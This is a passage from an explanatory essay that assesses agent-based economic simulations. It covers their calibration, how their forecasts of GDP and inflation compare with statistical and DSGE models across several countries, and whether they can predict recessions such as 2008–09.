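4. Train a neural network to work backwards from the output to the parameters. The network produces a probability distribution *q* for the parameters θ, and training minimises the average of −log *q*(θ) at the values that really produced each output. If *q* is 2 at the true value, the penalty is −0.69; if *q* is only 0.5 there, the penalty is +0.69. The network therefore learns to put high probability near the right answer without being more confident than the simulations justify.
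5. Give the trained network the real averages, here from 1990 to early 2013. The result is a distribution of parameter values that could have produced them.
6. Draw values from that distribution and run the forecasts with them.

Wiese and colleagues picked seven parameters that seemed to improve forecasts most. Three are switches. They tried all eight combinations of these, calibrated the rest each time, and kept the combination with the smallest error for GDP growth up to 2013. The values for Austria were:

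| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Firms adjust expected demand for their own growth prospects | Off |
| Firms raise prices when demand for their own product is strong | Off |
| Firms raise prices when their own costs rise | Off |
| Stock of finished goods that firms aim for, as a share of output | 0.10 |
| Weight of staff shortages in production plans | 0.53 |
| Weight of material shortages in production plans | 0.03 |
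| Weight of machine shortages in production plans | 0.18 |

A weight of 0 means that a firm ignores the shortage when it plans, and a weight of 1 means that it plans only what it can already make. Suppose a firm expects to sell 100 units and has staff for 80. With a weight of 0.53, it plans to make 100 − 0.53 × 20 = 89.4 units and tries to hire enough staff to make them. A firm that planned for 80 would never advertise the extra jobs, and if all firms did the same, the simulated economy would grow too slowly.

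The three switches were off in all 38 countries. They control features the Bank of Canada had added to make firms respond to their own customers and costs, so the more realistic rules made these forecasts worse. With the switches off, every firm raises its price by the same forecast rate of inflation, and a shortage has no direct effect on prices. Most rich countries had low and steady inflation for much of 1990 to 2013, so there was little variation for such rules to explain. The result is therefore weak evidence that firms' own costs didn't matter in 2022.

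The network also estimated some parameters much more precisely than others. Before calibration, every weight had a typical uncertainty of 0.29. For Austria, the uncertainty fell almost to zero for materials, but only to about 0.14 for staff and 0.17 for machines. The calibrated model forecast better than the Austrian model in 33 of the 38 countries, but five average growth rates are not much data for estimating four parameters, and averages don't show when a recession will come.

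## Forecast accuracy against rival models

Researchers have tested four whole-economy simulations against conventional forecasts: the Austrian, Canadian and Oxford models, and a much smaller one that builds its economy from a single input-output table. The Austrian model, the most thoroughly tested, forecasts GDP about as well as an AR(1) model. The larger advantages over conventional forecasts come from comparisons with weaker models or from an unusual scoring method.

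### Telling skill from luck

The modellers test the Austrian and Canadian models in the same way. They start the simulation in each quarter from early 2010 to late 2019, run it up to twelve quarters ahead, and compute an RMSE for each horizon. This produces 39 forecasts for one quarter ahead but only 28 for twelve quarters ahead. Twelve-quarter forecasts made a quarter apart share eleven of their quarters, and only three separate three-year periods fit into the decade.

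Most testers check for luck with the Diebold–Mariano test. For each forecast they subtract one model's squared error from the other's, and call the difference *d*. Then they compute

DM = (average of *d*) / (standard error of that average)

Suppose the simulation's squared error is 9 lower than a rival's in the first three-year period, the same in the second and 3 higher in the third. Its average advantage is 2, with a standard error of about 3.6, so the Diebold-Mariano (DM) statistic, which divides the first by the second, is only 0.55. A value beyond about 2 in either direction would be unlikely if the models were equally accurate, and with only three observations the threshold is higher. Testers usually report a p-value, the probability that two equally accurate models would show a gap at least that large. The full test also allows for the overlap between forecasts.

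With so few independent periods, this test can miss even a large advantage, so "not significantly different" doesn't mean that two models are equally good.

### The Austrian model against four rivals

Poledna and colleagues compared the Austrian model with several rivals, re-estimating each one every quarter on data since 1997. The VAR covered eight series: Austrian GDP, inflation, government consumption, exports and imports, euro-area GDP and inflation, and the interest rate on loans between banks. It had 72 coefficients, and the first estimates used about 50 quarters of data. They also tested a vector error correction model (VECM), a VAR in which series tend to return to their long-run relationships. The DSGE model was a two-region version of the Smets–Wouters model, with Austria as part of the euro area.

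Poledna and colleagues report most results as percentage gains or losses. Converted back into RMSEs, the errors for the level of GDP, in per cent, are:

| Model | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.26 | 2.12 | 2.89 |
| VAR | 0.45 | 0.82 | 1.78 | 4.06 | 5.83 |
| VECM | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 1.34 | 2.06 |
| DSGE | 0.51 | 0.81 | 1.36 | 2.16 | 2.78 |
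| Simulation | 0.51 | 0.78 | 1.33 | 2.19 | 2.97 |

At twelve quarters, the simulation's error was half the VAR's, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.50), and the much simpler AR(1) did just as well. The simulation, the AR(1) and the DSGE model were never more than about 8% apart. Poledna and colleagues acknowledge that AR models are hard to beat and that VARs with too many coefficients tend to forecast badly.

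The VECM, a purely statistical model, had the lowest forecast error for Austrian GDP at every horizon, about 30% below the simulation's at three years. It did worse than the simulation on inflation and government consumption, so it wasn't the best model overall.

The results for other series were mixed. At twelve quarters, the DSGE model's error for household consumption was 49% below the AR(1)'s and the simulation's was 20% below. At one quarter, the simulation's error was 16% above the AR(1)'s. The DSGE model's interest-rate errors were two and a half to three times the AR(1)'s, while the simulation's stayed within 4% of the AR(1)'s. Euro area rates were stuck near zero for much of the decade, and the standard DSGE model has no floor on rates. Replacing the actual rate with an estimate of what it would have been without the floor didn't help.

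### The Canadian model, 2010 to 2019

The Canadian results look stronger. In slides from February 2026, Poledna and colleagues show the simulation against a seven-series VAR and ToTEM III, the Bank of Canada's main DSGE model, over the same decade. The results again come as percentages of the VAR's error. At twelve quarters the VAR's RMSE for GDP is 2.24 and the simulation's gain is 33.4%, so the simulation's RMSE is 2.24 × (1 − 0.334) = 1.49. ToTEM's loss of 33.8% makes its RMSE 2.24 × 1.338 = 3.00. The same calculation for every horizon gives:

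| GDP error, % | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 0.48 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.90 | 2.24 |
| ToTEM III (DSGE) | 0.61 | 1.19 | 2.15 | 3.01 | 3.00 |
| Simulation | 0.48 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 1.51 | 1.49 |
| p-value, simulation against VAR | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The simulation and the VAR are equally accurate one quarter ahead. From one year ahead, the simulation is clearly more accurate, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Two and three years ahead, its error is about half of ToTEM's.

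The other series are less favourable to the simulation:

| Error, % | VAR | ToTEM III | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption, 1 quarter | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Consumption, 2 quarters | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Consumption, 12 quarters | 1.98 | 2.76 | 1.35 |
| Inflation, 4 quarters | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Inflation, 8 quarters | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Exports, 4 quarters | 3.53 | 3.29 | 3.75 |
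| Exports, 12 quarters | 4.65 | 3.50 | 6.44 |
| Investment, 12 quarters | 15.14 | 8.86 | 8.58 |
| Imports, 12 quarters | 13.83 | 4.85 | 2.82 |

The simulation forecasts consumption much worse than the VAR at short horizons, and the differences are statistically significant. ToTEM forecasts both inflation and exports better than the simulation at every horizon. The inflation result matters to a central bank that sets interest rates to control inflation. For exports, the simulation's error at three years is nearly twice as large as ToTEM's.

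Trade comes largely from outside the simulated economy, as in the Austrian version, so the agents' behavior explains little of the export errors. It also explains little of the simulation's accuracy on imports, where it beats rival models by the widest margin.

It's hard to judge how much better the simulation forecasts GDP, because the table compares it with a VAR but not with an AR(1). The VAR has to estimate 56 coefficients from about 50 quarters of data at the start of the test, and its error for imports three years ahead is almost 14%. In Austria, a similar VAR had twice the AR(1)'s error at three years, so the simulation only matched the AR(1) when it halved the VAR's error. In Canada, the simulation's error was a third lower than the VAR's, which could be a real advantage or could again be no better than an AR(1).

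### An independent test in Austria and Italy

Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti (2025), in *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model*, rebuilt the Austrian model's starting data and parameters from the European statistics, repeated the forecasts and then adapted the model to Italy. Theirs is the most useful test of the model because they weren't involved in building it. They compared its forecasts with those of an AR(1), a VAR with five series, and an ARMA model, which also uses its own past errors. They chose the ARMA model's structure separately for each series.

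The replication's errors for the simulation and the AR(1) model in Austria were very close to those Poledna and colleagues had published. Very few of the differences between the simulation and its rivals were statistically significant, and the replicators judge the simulation's accuracy comparable to that of basic econometric models.

Adapting the model to Italy meant filling gaps in the Italian statistics. For instance, data on machines and buildings were available for only 47 of the 62 industries, so the rest was split according to how much value each industry added. The simulation forecast Italian GDP worse than the AR(1) and the VAR up to a year ahead, and slightly better than all its rivals at two and three years. Household consumption followed the same pattern. Italy's economy was more volatile than Austria's during the 2010s, but the simulation's forecasts soon approached the same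 average growth whichever quarter they started from, so they barely reflected whether the economy was expanding or shrinking.

Di Domenico and colleagues conclude that the simulation generally does better at two to three years. In Austria, though, its GDP error at three years was slightly higher than the AR(1)'s. Its gains at that horizon were in household consumption (about 20%) and government consumption (about 30%), with p-values between roughly 0.6 and 0.8. Government consumption follows its own AR(1) in the simulation, with no input from the agents, so that gain probably comes from a slightly different version of the same statistical formula.

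They also varied the number of agents. At a scale of 1:100,000, each simulated agent stands for 100,000 real ones, which shrinks Austria's population to about ninety people. The table gives the simulation's gain (+) or loss (−) against the AR(1) for Austrian GDP:

| Scale | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:100,000 | +9.0% | −1.0% | −4.9% |
| 1:1,000 | +8.1% | +1.2% | −8.8% |
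| 1:1 | +7.8% | +1.9% | −2.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and adding agents doesn't consistently make the forecasts more accurate. The same was true of Italy, up to a scale of 1:10. Di Domenico and colleagues think this is because the agents are so alike that adding more of them changes little. They all use the same forecast of growth and inflation, firms in one industry all have the same production recipe, and households all spend the same share of their income. Customers can also look for sellers anywhere in the country without losing time, so firms nearly always sell their goods.

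This undermines the simplest argument for the approach, that a forecast improves when the model includes everybody. More varied agents might still help, but Di Domenico and colleagues warn that they could also make forecasts worse by introducing frictions that disrupt the simulated economy.

### What the AR(1) inside the model contributes

Di Domenico and colleagues suggest that the simulation performs like an AR(1) because AR(1) processes drive it. They tested this by changing the model one piece at a time.

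The most revealing change concerned the formula with which agents predict output. The original applies the AR(1) to the level of output, so the growth that agents expect is

expected growth = β − (1 − α) · log *Y*ₜ₋₁

With α at 0.97, a 1% fall in output last quarter raises agents' expected growth by only 0.03 percentage points, so they expect nearly the same growth after a bad quarter as after a good one. By contrast, an AR(1) fitted to growth rates, like the one in the first section, gives a lower forecast after a bad quarter.

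When Di Domenico and colleagues applied the formula to growth rates for the agents, the government and foreign trade, the one-quarter-ahead forecast error fell by 28.7% for GDP and 30.9% for household consumption. Both improvements were statistically significant. Forecasts two to three years ahead became worse, though not significantly. This small statistical change improved short-term accuracy more than increasing the number of agents a hundred-thousandfold did.

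Other changes mattered less. Agents who estimated their formula from only the last three or five years, instead of all data since 1996, predicted inflation better and GDP slightly worse. Di Domenico and colleagues also replaced the firms' growth forecast with simple rules. In one version, a firm made exactly what customers had asked for last quarter. In another, it extended the latest change in demand:

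planned output = last demand + *w* · (last demand − demand the quarter before)

with *w* at 0.3 for cautious firms and 1.3 for bold ones. The forecasts hardly changed in accuracy. Allowing firms to subtract unsold stock from their plans, which the original rule fails to do, helped GDP forecasts slightly in the short term.

The forecasts hold up under such different rules, which is reassuring because critics worry that the rules are arbitrary. But this also suggests that firms' decisions have little influence on the forecasts. In 50-year test runs, Di Domenico and colleagues found that the simulated economy's growth depended largely on government spending, exports and imports, each of which follows an exogenous AR(1) process. Credit and banks hardly affected the totals. The researchers describe the model as "functioning primarily as a macroeconometric model", to which the detailed data on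 industries and people contribute only marginally.

For their conditional forecasts, Poledna and colleagues gave both the Austrian simulation and an AR(1) the actual paths of exports, imports and government consumption. At twelve quarters, the AR(1)'s error for GDP fell from 2.89 to 1.44 and the simulation's from 2.97 to about 1.26. Knowing the three series cut both errors by at least half, while the difference between the two models' errors was at most about 12%. Part of the improvement comes from the fact that these series are themselves components of GDP.

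The simulation used the information slightly better than the AR(1), with gains of 8% to 13% at horizons of a year or more, but the gains are not statistically significant (p-values are around 0.65 or higher). This is the most encouraging hint in the Austrian results that the agents and industry links improve forecasts, though only conditional ones.

### The Oxford model in 38 countries

One way round the shortage of quarters is to test a model on many countries. Wiese and colleagues started the calibrated Oxford model in each of 20 quarters from 2013 to 2017 in each of the 38 OECD countries, which makes 760 starting points. They ran it 1,000 times from each, for three years, and did the same with the Austrian model. The table shows the reduction in error relative to an AR(1), where a minus sign means a larger error:

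| Series | Austrian model, 1 quarter | Austrian model, 3 years | Oxford model, 1 quarter | Oxford model, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | −3% | −10% | 41% | 62% |
| Inflation | −2% | 2% | 44% | 63% |
| Household consumption | −12% | −22% | 60% | 44% |
| Government consumption | 1% | 0% | 73% | 45% |
| Investment | 30% | 31% | 62% | 58% |

The Austrian model forecast GDP less accurately than the AR(1) at every horizon, which roughly agrees with the Austrian and Italian tests. The Oxford model had lower errors than the Austrian one in 33 of the 38 countries. If the two were equally good and the countries independent, the Oxford model would have lower errors in at least 33 countries about twice in a million tries. The countries aren't independent, because most trade heavily with one another and had booms and slumps at similar times. Even so, the calibrated Oxford model probably beats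 its Austrian predecessor on this measure.

The margins over the AR(1) are surprisingly large. No other model tested in this field cuts the AR(1)'s GDP error by anything like 40% one quarter ahead, and the scoring may explain some of the gap. Wiese and colleagues computed an error for each of the 1,000 runs, rather than averaging the runs into one forecast, and took the median. They then took the median again over countries and starting quarters. The resulting score depends on how much the runs scatter as well as how good the forecast is.

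Suppose two models have the same average forecast, and the outcome typically differs from it by 1 point. If every run of the first model gives that average, its typical error is 1. If the second model's runs typically differ from the average by 1 point, its typical error is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4. The first model's error is then 29% lower, even though the average forecasts are the same. Wiese and colleagues describe the AR(1)'s error, too, as a median over 1,000 trajectories, so some of the Oxford model's advantage may come from smaller random swings in its runs.

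They chose medians because a few extreme cases can't distort them, which helps when some countries have poor data or unusual years. But with medians, very large misses count no more than moderate ones, and a finance ministry most wants to avoid large misses. Each score also averages over every quarter up to the horizon, so the AR(1)'s GDP error rises only from 0.7% at one quarter to 1.1% at three years. These AR(1) errors aren't comparable with those in the Austrian and Canadian tables.

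Wiese and colleagues also compared the models using Bayes factors, which don't depend on the medians. A Bayes factor is the probability that one model assigned to the real data, divided by the probability that the other assigned. Neither probability has a formula here, so they trained a neural network on three-year histories generated by the two models, to guess which model had produced each one. The network's odds for the real history approximate the Bayes factor. About 65% of the factors favoured the Oxford model, and the rest favoured the older model.

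That is a much narrower win than 33 out of 38. The method is harsh on the Oxford model because it averages over all the parameter values that were possible before calibration, including bad ones. Wiese and colleagues point out that a more sensible range would probably have helped their model. The true margin may lie between the two results, but the Bayes factors compare the Oxford model only with the Austrian one, not with a good statistical model.

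### A forecast from one input-output table

Di Domenico and colleagues found that a simulation of ninety people forecasts as well as one of nine million. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* uses a small simulation too and removes nearly all the data. The simulation has about 2,000 workers in 64 industries and begins with one input-output table, the size of the workforce and the normal unemployment rate. Workers start a firm when they see unmet demand, and a firm closes when its wealth falls below zero. Over 240 to 300 simulated months, subsidies keep the young firms alive and then phase out, until about 340 firms reproduce the flows in the table. The simulation then runs freely for twelve months, and a straight line fitted to those months gives the growth rate used as the forecast for the following year.

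The modeller repeated this for Austria with each table from 2010 to 2018, averaging twelve runs a year. The mean absolute error, or average size of the misses, was 1.22 percentage points over the nine forecast years and 0.42 over the five described as normal, 2011 and 2016 to 2019. For each year from 2012 to 2015, the simulation forecast growth of roughly 2.5% to 3.2%, but the euro area's debt crisis and its aftermath held actual growth to about 1% or less.

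The work lists year-by-year forecasts by seven institutions, including WIFO, the Austrian Institute of Economic Research. These make it possible to check the comparison:

| Forecaster | All nine years | Five "normal" years |
|---|---|---|
| Single-table simulation | 1.22 | 0.42 |
| WIFO | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| European Commission | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Always forecasting 2% | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Austrian model, given actual trade and government spending | 0.51 | 0.60 |

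*The Free-Market Algorithm* (Jaraiz, 2026), a companion work, reports much higher errors for the professional forecasters over the nine years: 0.91 for WIFO, described as the best of them, and 1.15 for the Commission. Those figures don't match the listed forecasts, which give errors between 0.54 and 0.69 for all seven institutions, about half the simulation's error. WIFO's error in the normal years also appears as both 0.48 and 0.52, and the listed forecasts give 0.52.

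The simulation's lead in the normal years is fragile for several reasons:

- Nobody could have known in advance which years would be normal. Those five years had growth close to 2%, so choosing them favours any method that always predicts steady growth.
- The outcomes differ. The comparison scores the simulation against Eurostat's growth figures and the institutions against those of Statistics Austria, which put growth in 2019 at 1.4% and 1.8%. Always forecasting 2% has an error of 0.54 in the normal years on the first set and 0.40 on the second.
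- The average of twelve runs is itself uncertain by 0.2 to 0.4 points, more than the gap between the simulation and WIFO.

In Sweden the average error over nine years was 1.27 points, similar to Austria's. For Germany it was 3.68 points, and the forecast was too high every year, probably because the model assumes steady demand for German exports and because its households spend more as they acquire houses and other durable goods, which feeds further growth. For France the simulation forecast growth of 11.7% in 2017 and a fall of 9.9% in 2018, but the economy grew by about 2% in both years. The average error for France is 2.76 points without these two years and about 4.5 with them.

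This small simulation and the Austrian model are very different, but both start from an input-output table and both forecast Austria well. Forecasting 2% growth every year, without any table, also did well in the normal years. The models' shared success is therefore better evidence that Austrian growth was easy to predict in those years than that the table accounts for most of their accuracy, the conclusion the comparison is meant to support. The German and French results show that the table alone contributes little to accuracy when demand from abroad or at home falls short.

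### Data no forecaster had

All of these tests measure how well a model would have forecast in the past, and most use data that nobody had at the time. Poledna and colleagues used the final revised figures. They note that figures as first published would generally be better for such a test but might not be consistent with one another, and they left a real-time test for later.

The problem is worse for simulations than for an AR(1), because Austrian input-output tables come out about four to five years late. A forecaster at the end of 2010 would have had a table for about 2005 or 2006, while the simulation in the test used the one for 2010. For Italy, Di Domenico and colleagues had tables only for 2010 and for 2015 to 2019 and filled the gap with averages, so forecasts from 2012 may partly reflect data from 2015. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* calls its forecasts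 out-of-sample, and each one uses only the previous year's table, but those tables come from an edition that Eurostat published years after the test period. WIFO and the other institutions had only the data available in the autumn when they made their forecasts.

Nobody has measured how much a newer input-output table improves the simulations' forecasts. An industry's mix of inputs changes slowly, so an old table may do nearly as well. The state of the economy in the latest quarter matters more in a short-term forecast, and early GDP figures can be quite inaccurate. A real-time test, which gives each forecast only the data available at the time, could settle the question. It could use existing software, and archives keep the early figures for many countries.

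### Who chose the rivals

The people who built the simulations also ran the tests, except in the Italian replication. Modellers know the weak points of their own work and can improve it until it beats the rival models, often without meaning to. They rarely put as much effort into improving the rivals.

The Austrian comparison was fairer than most in this respect. Its DSGE model follows an earlier one by Katrin Rabitsch, a co-author of the simulation, so someone who knew DSGE models contributed to both. Poledna and colleagues list features that could improve the DSGE model, including banks in trouble and households that differ from one another, and don't claim to have beaten the best one possible. In the Canadian comparison, ToTEM was a model that the Bank of Canada used.

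None of the published comparisons includes a good Bayesian VAR, which would limit the damage from having too many coefficients. That problem spoiled the plain VARs' forecasts in Austria and probably in Canada. Farmer wrote in 2025 that his group was comparing the Oxford model with state-of-the-art Bayesian models in many countries to get statistically meaningful results. He leaves open whether the simulations can beat conventional models, and expects economists to adopt them only if they do. The Canadian and Oxford results give him some reason for optimism, but both tests included too few rivals to settle the question.

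Publishing forecasts before the outcome is known would remove most of these doubts, because nobody could revise the data, drop awkward years or adjust the model afterwards. The Oxford group did this for the British lockdown in May 2020, but all the results in this section come from forecasts made after the event.

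## Whether simulations can forecast recessions

The comparisons so far mostly cover the 2010s, when growth was fairly steady, but conventional forecasts fail worst in crises. Soukup (2025) found in *Limits of Forecasting in the Face of Economic Shocks* that the Czech finance ministry's forecasts of GDP and inflation became much less accurate after the financial crisis, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine began.

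Hommes and Poledna (2023), in *Analyzing and forecasting economic crises with an agent-based model*, report that a simulation can do better. Cars Hommes, an economist at the University of Amsterdam and the Bank of Canada, co-authored both the Austrian and Canadian models. He and Poledna extended the Austrian model to the euro area and found that it forecast a recession around 2008–09 from data up to the end of 2006, without any outside shock. In the journal version, *Forecasting economic crises* (2026), they go further and write that the model "endogenously predicts the onset of the Great Recession". Their results support a weaker claim. The model produced a recession at about the right time, but it needed the actual path of exports to get the depth right, and Hommes and Poledna designed it long after the crisis.

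### How a credit crunch builds up in the model

Each agent in the euro-area model represents 1,000 real ones, which gives about 340,000 households and 23,000 firms. It differs from the Austrian model in four main ways:

- Agents forecast growth and inflation with a small VAR instead of an AR(1). The VAR includes the interest rate and this quarter's growth in exports and government spending, which agents know before they make their plans.
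- Firms subtract unsold stock from their production plans.
- The interest rate responds to expected growth and inflation in the simulated economy, because the euro area is large enough to influence its own central bank.
- A firm that can't borrow enough cuts its investment.

The fourth change matters most for crises. In the Austrian model, a firm plans to replace its worn-out machines whether or not it gets a loan. In the euro-area model,

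investment = machines that wear out − (loan requested − loan granted) / price of machines

Suppose the firm from the Austrian example, which owes 100 and is 2.8 short of cash, wants to replace machines worth 4. Its machines and buildings are worth 160. If the bank lends up to 60% of their value, the firm can owe at most 96. It owes 95 after this quarter's repayment, so the bank lends it only 1. The firm is still 1.8 short, so it buys machines worth 2.2 instead of 4.

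The firms that make the machines now sell and earn less, so they need bigger loans. Some are near their own limits and cut investment too, and the slump spreads. Hommes and Poledna also describe a second loop through asset prices. If the price of machines falls by 2%, the first firm's limit drops to about 94, so it gets no loan and buys machines worth only 1.2. This second loop is probably weaker in the model, because firms set prices from costs and expected inflation and don't cut them when demand falls.

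According to Hommes and Poledna, the simulated crisis builds up in the years before 2008 because firms invest heavily while interest rates are high and profits are low, so their debts grow. A small change in the value of their assets then pushes many firms over the limit.

The timing of this crunch depends on an assumption about debts. Official statistics don't show how much each industry owes, so the modellers divide total company debt among firms in proportion to their machines and buildings. Every simulated firm therefore starts with the same ratio of debt to collateral, so many are likely to reach the limit at about the same time. Real firms' debts differ widely, so some would run out of credit years before others. A slightly higher or lower limit could also move the simulated crisis by several quarters, but Hommes and Poledna don't show runs with different limits.

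### What a straight-line approximation loses

Economists usually solve a DSGE model by finding its steady state, the point where it settles without shocks, and replacing every curve with its tangent line at that point. This approximation works well near the steady state. But the firm in the example invests 4 when its debt is well below the limit, and less when its debt is too close to the limit. At a steady state with moderate debt, the tangent line is flat, so the firm in the approximation would invest 4 however much it owed.

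A linear model also responds twice as strongly to a shock twice as large, so it can't turn a small disturbance into a crash. In the Financial Investigator interview *Cars Hommes* (2025), Hommes objects, as Farmer does, that such a model can treat a crisis only as a big outside shock.

This is a good criticism of the usual method, but DSGE models don't have to be solved this way. *Confidence Collapse in a Multi-Household, Self-Reflexive DSGE Model* (2019) describes one in which households lose confidence when others spend less. When this feedback is moderate, the economy has rare, short crises. When it is strong, a mild shock can push the economy into a long slump. So the journal article's conclusion that non-linear loops are essential for predicting crises may be right, but it doesn't favour agent-based models in particular.

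The confidence model also shows how hard such forecasts may be. Crises still occur in it when shocks are tiny, but their probability is then so small and so sensitive to details that the model's builders call that probability "unknowable". A model can therefore explain how crises happen without giving a usable warning. The same is true of the leverage cycle described earlier, which crashes even without shocks.

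### Twelve quarters from the end of 2006

Hommes and Poledna set up the model with data up to the fourth quarter of 2006 and, as in the Austrian tests, averaged 500 runs of twelve quarters. In reality, euro-area GDP fell by about 1.7% in the last quarter of 2008 and 3.0% in the first quarter of 2009, and began to recover in the third quarter. They compared three versions of the model with these figures:

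| Version | Data from after 2006 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Without the credit loop | None | No crisis; a forecast much like the DSGE model's |
| With the credit loop | None | A recession around the worst phase of the real one, but milder |
| With the credit loop and actual exports | Exports up to the end of 2009 | Annual GDP almost exactly right, and quarterly GDP very close |

Only the second version forecasts a recession unaided. An AR(1) model and a Smets–Wouters DSGE model, both fitted to the same data, forecast no recession.

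The third version is a conditional forecast that uses information no forecaster had. Exports equal well over a third of euro-area GDP, so the collapse in world trade was a large part of the recession. The agents also knew each quarter's fall in exports when they made their plans. This version does show that the model's account of 2009 is consistent, because a fall in exports of the actual size, together with the credit loop, produces the right fall in GDP.

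The simulated growth rates in the run from 2006 have a fat tail, which means that large falls are much more common than in an AR(1), whose growth rates follow a bell curve. In a comparison by Poledna and colleagues, the model's growth rates are more spread out for the crisis than for a "normal" year. This spread could be more useful than the average, since a finance ministry could use it to see that the risk of a slump had risen. But Hommes and Poledna don't say in what share of the runs a recession occurred, or when. If it came in different quarters in different runs, averaging would make it look milder, on top of the effect of the missing fall in exports.

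The industry results fit the credit explanation. In the unaided forecast, construction shrank almost as much as it really did, as one would expect if firms can't borrow to build. Manufacturing, which exports more, shrank too little.

The real crisis started largely outside the euro area, with American mortgages, and reached Europe partly through banks' losses. The model has a single bank and no American mortgages, and its forecast for the finance industry doesn't include all the losses. Its recession happens because European firms have borrowed too much, which was only part of the problem. Because the model leaves out much of what caused the crisis, it may have got the timing right partly by luck.

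### Errors during the crisis

Hommes and Poledna also started the models in each of the eight quarters from early 2007 to late 2008. Converted into RMSEs as before, the GDP errors in per cent are:

| Model | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 0.86 | 1.87 | 3.81 | 6.56 | 8.16 |
| VAR | 0.72 | 1.72 | 3.66 | 6.35 | 7.99 |
| DSGE | 1.03 | 1.81 | 2.99 | 3.96 | 4.05 |
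| Simulation without the credit loop | 0.85 | 1.92 | 3.93 | 6.67 | 8.40 |
| Simulation with the credit loop | 1.13 | 2.18 | 3.87 | 4.29 | 3.77 |

The credit loop more than halved the simulation's error at three years. But up to a year ahead, the simulation with the loop was less accurate than the AR(1) and the VAR. The DSGE model, which had missed the recession, was more accurate than the simulation up to two years ahead. If the simulation had predicted the timing of the crisis correctly, its advantage should have been largest at short horizons. Part of the explanation may be that a slump that starts too early in the simulation adds to the error in every quarter until the real one begins.

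The three-year forecasts in this test are for 2010 and 2011, after the recession had ended. The simulation's low error at that horizon therefore shows that it correctly forecast that output would stay low, but not that it could predict when output would fall.

The simulation did best on investment, as expected from the credit loop. Its error three years ahead was 2.7%, compared with 10.3% for the DSGE model.

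The best evidence for the loop comes from conditional forecasts for the whole period from 2005 to 2019. When the models were given the actual path of exports and government consumption, the simulation's GDP error at three years was 1.5% with the loop and 2.5% without it. A VAR given the same information had an error of 2.6%. Hommes and Poledna's one-sided test of the loop version against the VAR gave a p-value of 0.07, so the ordinary two-sided p-value would be about twice as high.

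### The debt crisis and the pandemic

From 2010, several euro-area governments had trouble repaying their debts, and growth in the area was zero or negative for eight consecutive quarters from the spring of 2011. Starting from the end of 2010, the AR(1) and the DSGE model forecast growth of around 0.5% in each of those quarters, or about 4% in total. The simulation with the credit loop forecast persistently low growth, while the version without it did not forecast the slump.

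In the paper's strongest unaided result, the simulation's GDP error at three years was 2.0% for forecasts that started between 2010 and 2012, compared with 3.8% for the AR(1) and 5.3% for the DSGE model. The simulation did worse than the AR(1) on inflation at every horizon, with errors 13% to 49% larger.

Adding the actual cuts in government spending improved the GDP forecast only a little, so Hommes and Poledna conclude that the slump came more from firms' finances than from austerity. The model can't show this, because its government can always borrow, as in the Austrian model. It therefore leaves out the fear of default that made borrowing much more expensive for firms in countries such as Greece or Spain. The forecast was right about the slow growth, but the model can't show how much of it was due to firms, banks or governments.

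The pandemic results aren't forecasts of the recession. Hommes and Poledna started the model at the end of 2019, cut each firm's output plan using the actual growth of its industry in the first two quarters of 2020, and fed in actual trade and government spending for those quarters. With these inputs, the simulated economy was almost certain to shrink about as much as the real one, and it did. The UK forecast of May 2020 was a much harder test because it was made before the outcome was known.

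The simulation correctly forecast a quick recovery from the lockdown. It missed the later rise in inflation until the modellers gave it the actual volumes and prices of exports, imports and government consumption for the whole two years. Simulated inflation then rose as it did in reality, partly because the price increases were already in the inputs. The simulated central bank also raised interest rates, while the real one left them unchanged.

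### False alarms

Testing the model means counting its false alarms, as it does for the economists said to have foreseen 2008. Hommes and Poledna started the model in each of 48 quarters from 2005 to 2016, but they show its path from only two, the ends of 2006 and 2010. They chose both knowing that a slump had followed.

Their error figures allow a rough check on the other quarters. Squared errors add up, so one can subtract those of the two crisis periods from the total for all 48 starting quarters and work out the RMSE for the rest. For GDP three years ahead, this gives:

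| Starting quarters | DSGE | Simulation without the credit loop | Simulation with the credit loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 (8) | 4.0 | 8.4 | 3.8 |
| 2010–2012 (12) | 5.3 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| All the others (28) | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| All 48 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

Over all 48 quarters, the simulation with the loop was about as accurate as the DSGE model. It was clearly more accurate in the debt crisis and clearly less accurate in the 28 quarters outside the two crisis periods, where its error was about 50% higher. False alarms could explain the higher error, but those quarters include 2005, 2006 and 2009, so some of it may come from missing the depth of the recession or the strength of the recovery. Hommes and Poledna acknowledge that the version with the loop may forecast less well in general, which they attribute to poor data about firms' debts. They have the paths for all 48 starting quarters,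 so they could show whether there were false alarms by listing the quarters in which the model forecast a recession.

False alarms matter because recessions are rare. Suppose a recession starts in one year out of eight, and a model correctly predicts 80% of recessions but also gives a warning in 20% of the other years. In 80 years it will give eight correct warnings and 14 false ones, so a government that acted on every warning would be wrong nearly two times out of three.

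Fouliard, Rey and Stavrakeva (2022), in *Is this Time Different?*, report that their statistical early-warning model predicted the Great Depression and every later systemic financial crisis in a panel of countries, using only earlier data. They also tested it on the decades after the Second World War, when such crises were rare, and it generally didn't predict too many.

### Rules written after the crisis

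The modellers set the parameters for the 2006 forecast using only data up to that year, but they chose the model's rules much later. Poledna and colleagues published the first version of the Austrian model in 2020. Hommes and Poledna added the credit loop in 2023 because economists had spent years criticising the standard models for leaving finance out. A forecaster in 2006 might have left the loop out, as most did, and the simulation without it missed the crisis.

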